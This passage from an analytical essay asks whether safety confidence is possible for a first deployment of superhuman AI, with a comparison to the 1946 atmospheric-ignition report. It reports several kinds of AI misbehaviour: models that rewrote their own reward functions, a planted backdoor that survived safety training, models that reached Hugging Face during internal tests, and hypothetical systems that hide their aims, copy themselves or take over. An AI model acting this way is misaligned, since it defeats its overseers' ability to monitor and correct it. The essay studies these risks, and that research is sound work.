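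Long's argument is strongest against a safety case for a system with broad powers, and weaker when the same system has a narrow role and other safeguards enforce the limits. Assessors might justifiably be confident that a model is safe when it can only answer chemistry questions on an isolated computer, but not when it has internet access. The confidence thesis can therefore be false for one use of a superhuman system and true for another.

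### Partial failures as warnings

The best reply to the first-attempt argument is that developers will probably get many attempts before the dangerous one. Barak expects a series of AI systems to do the work of an intern, then of a junior and a senior employee, with more real power at each stage. He therefore rejects the picture of Bob going directly from mock dictator to real one. If some of these systems had hidden aims, they would have to conceal them perfectly for years while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks this very unlikely and expects to see failures of increasing size, though he concedes that people might explain them away.

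In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso adds that no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Smooth progress also gives researchers time to work with near-human systems. A commenter on *The Problem*, a summary of the case for expecting disaster, judged that having three years to do so would make a takeover about three times less likely.

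Yudkowsky replies that even if progress is gradual, methods developed on weaker systems must still work on later ones, because at some point failures will kill people instead of giving them something to study. Other participants in the discussion under Barak's review add that people will correct the failures they can see. These participants argue that missing just one kind of failure that appears when a takeover becomes possible would be enough for disaster, since people could not repeat that test.

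The disagreement is largely about how often a misaligned series of models would reveal itself. Let $f$ be the chance that each misaligned generation fails visibly. If these chances are independent and an aligned generation never fails in this way, a clean record over $n$ generations has a likelihood ratio in favour of alignment of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^n}$$

If $f$ is 30%, eight clean generations give a ratio of about 17, but if $f$ is 1%, the ratio is only about 1.08, which is almost no evidence. Barak's argument implies that $f$ is fairly high. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that $f$ is low for any system clever enough to wait, although such a system might still make a risky early attempt if it expected a more powerful rival to replace it.

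Present safety methods have already failed at least once, in the Hugging Face incident. This supports Barak's prediction that failures will be visible before they are fatal, but it gives no reason for confidence that those methods are adequate. Early failures help most by giving developers a reason to stop and learn, which is valuable even when nobody can yet write a convincing safety case.

Evidence from weaker systems has nevertheless changed some experts' minds considerably. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 would justify that change, but the remaining risk is still far above any ordinary engineering limit.

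Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was less reassured. He told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Models have since produced proofs that people had not found, so researchers can now study oversight of systems that are superhuman in parts of mathematics. Such proofs are unusually easy to check, so successful oversight there is only weak evidence that oversight will work in other areas.

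### Models built to misbehave

Researchers can deliberately build misaligned systems instead of waiting for them to appear. These *model organisms* are models with a known fault, so researchers can test detectors and corrections on them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic values them as "a testing ground for iteration". They give researchers many attempts at a problem that might otherwise allow only one.

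Canale's experiments with a planted backdoor show both the benefit and the limit of this approach. The backdoor made a model give a fixed hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples. If they didn't, it survived safety training in four of the five model sizes. If a model's willingness to take over depended on a real opportunity that training never provided, that opportunity would be like a trigger the trainers didn't know.

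A deliberately created fault also may not resemble a natural one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models were trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. The models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to do that. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training didn't eliminate it. The review treats the result as evidence of what models can do, and leaves open whether they would do it under more natural conditions.

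A method that fails on a simple test model is unlikely to be adequate for a superhuman one. Succeeding on the test model is one necessary step, and it is stronger evidence if the researchers who built the faulty test model hid the fault from those who had to find it.

### Releasing a system only as far as the evidence reaches

A developer can also keep each new use close to those that have already gone well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding protections against misuse and large-scale misalignment at release. OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide checks, under which the limits on capability would change as confidence in safety improves. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company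 wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

This answers premise 2 well as long as every step is small. If agents have worked reliably on one-hour tasks under supervision, a trial with two-hour tasks requires only a modest extrapolation. A developer that never goes beyond what its evidence covers might never need to make the dangerous leap.

However, this reply holds only if the restrictions work even when the system works against them, and if a step that looks small to the developer also adds little danger. Doubling the length of an agent's task could leave its chance of taking over at zero, or it could give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere. Starting the staged approach at release may also be too late. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during internal tests, so the approach has to cover training and testing too.

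Competition makes it harder for developers to keep to small steps, because a company that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a reason to doubt that developers will limit themselves, but it doesn't affect whether the evidence would justify confidence if they did.

### The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

People have occasionally had good reason for confidence about a dangerous first attempt. During the American atomic bomb project, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The physicists could not test this on a small scale and then correct a failure on a large one.

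They calculated instead. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller summarised the work in a report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. As Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, electrons in very hot air emit X-rays. The air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away. The report defined a "safety factor":

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}$$

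If this ratio is above one, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out. The ratio was above one at every temperature, even under what the physicists called "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts, but it fell as the temperature rose. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's lowest value, about 1.6, which the physicists considered disquieting.

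Reaching such temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any then under consideration. The report, also quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, added that even with such bombs, the transfer of energy from electrons to light would provide a further margin of safety.

Bethe made a separate argument in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* posted in 2020. He compared the material around a bomb with the centres of ordinary stars, which are much hotter, at about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions would therefore be less frequent around the bomb than in stars, where they already occur under harsher conditions.

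None of this gave certainty. The report called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. An error in the rate of energy production as large as the one in the Castle Bravo prediction would have exceeded a margin of 1.6. But the physicists had grounds for confidence. They could describe exactly how the disaster would happen, and their theory applied to the new conditions. They could also calculate a margin under pessimistic assumptions and compare the result with stars.

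AI developers have no comparable theory. They can predict how a larger model's error in predicting text will fall, but not what goals the model will have. An AI system could take over through many different sequences of events, so there is no single reaction whose rate anyone can calculate. Nobody can state a ratio between a system's tendency to seize power and whatever restrains it. There is also no equivalent of a star, a more powerful system of the same kind that people have observed to be safe.

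Even an excellent theory may fail outside the range in which people have tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would have an enormous record of successful predictions, yet the delivery would fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. A slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit would be one of the few warnings. To prevent the disaster, a regulator would have to refuse permission because of that unexplained anomaly, despite all the successful predictions.

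Few technologies could meet a standard that treats every anomaly as a reason to stop. The example is more persuasive as a guide to which evidence to examine. When a first failure would be fatal, one unexplained result may matter more than a thousand more successes of a familiar kind. AI research has many unexplained results, including safety trends that reverse from one generation of models to the next.

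In his review, Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. They do accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories, as the designers of some space probes did. Their argument therefore supports the known-methods version of the confidence thesis for systems that could take over. A theory that correctly predicted how models' aims change between generations, including the cases that now look irregular, would weaken their argument.
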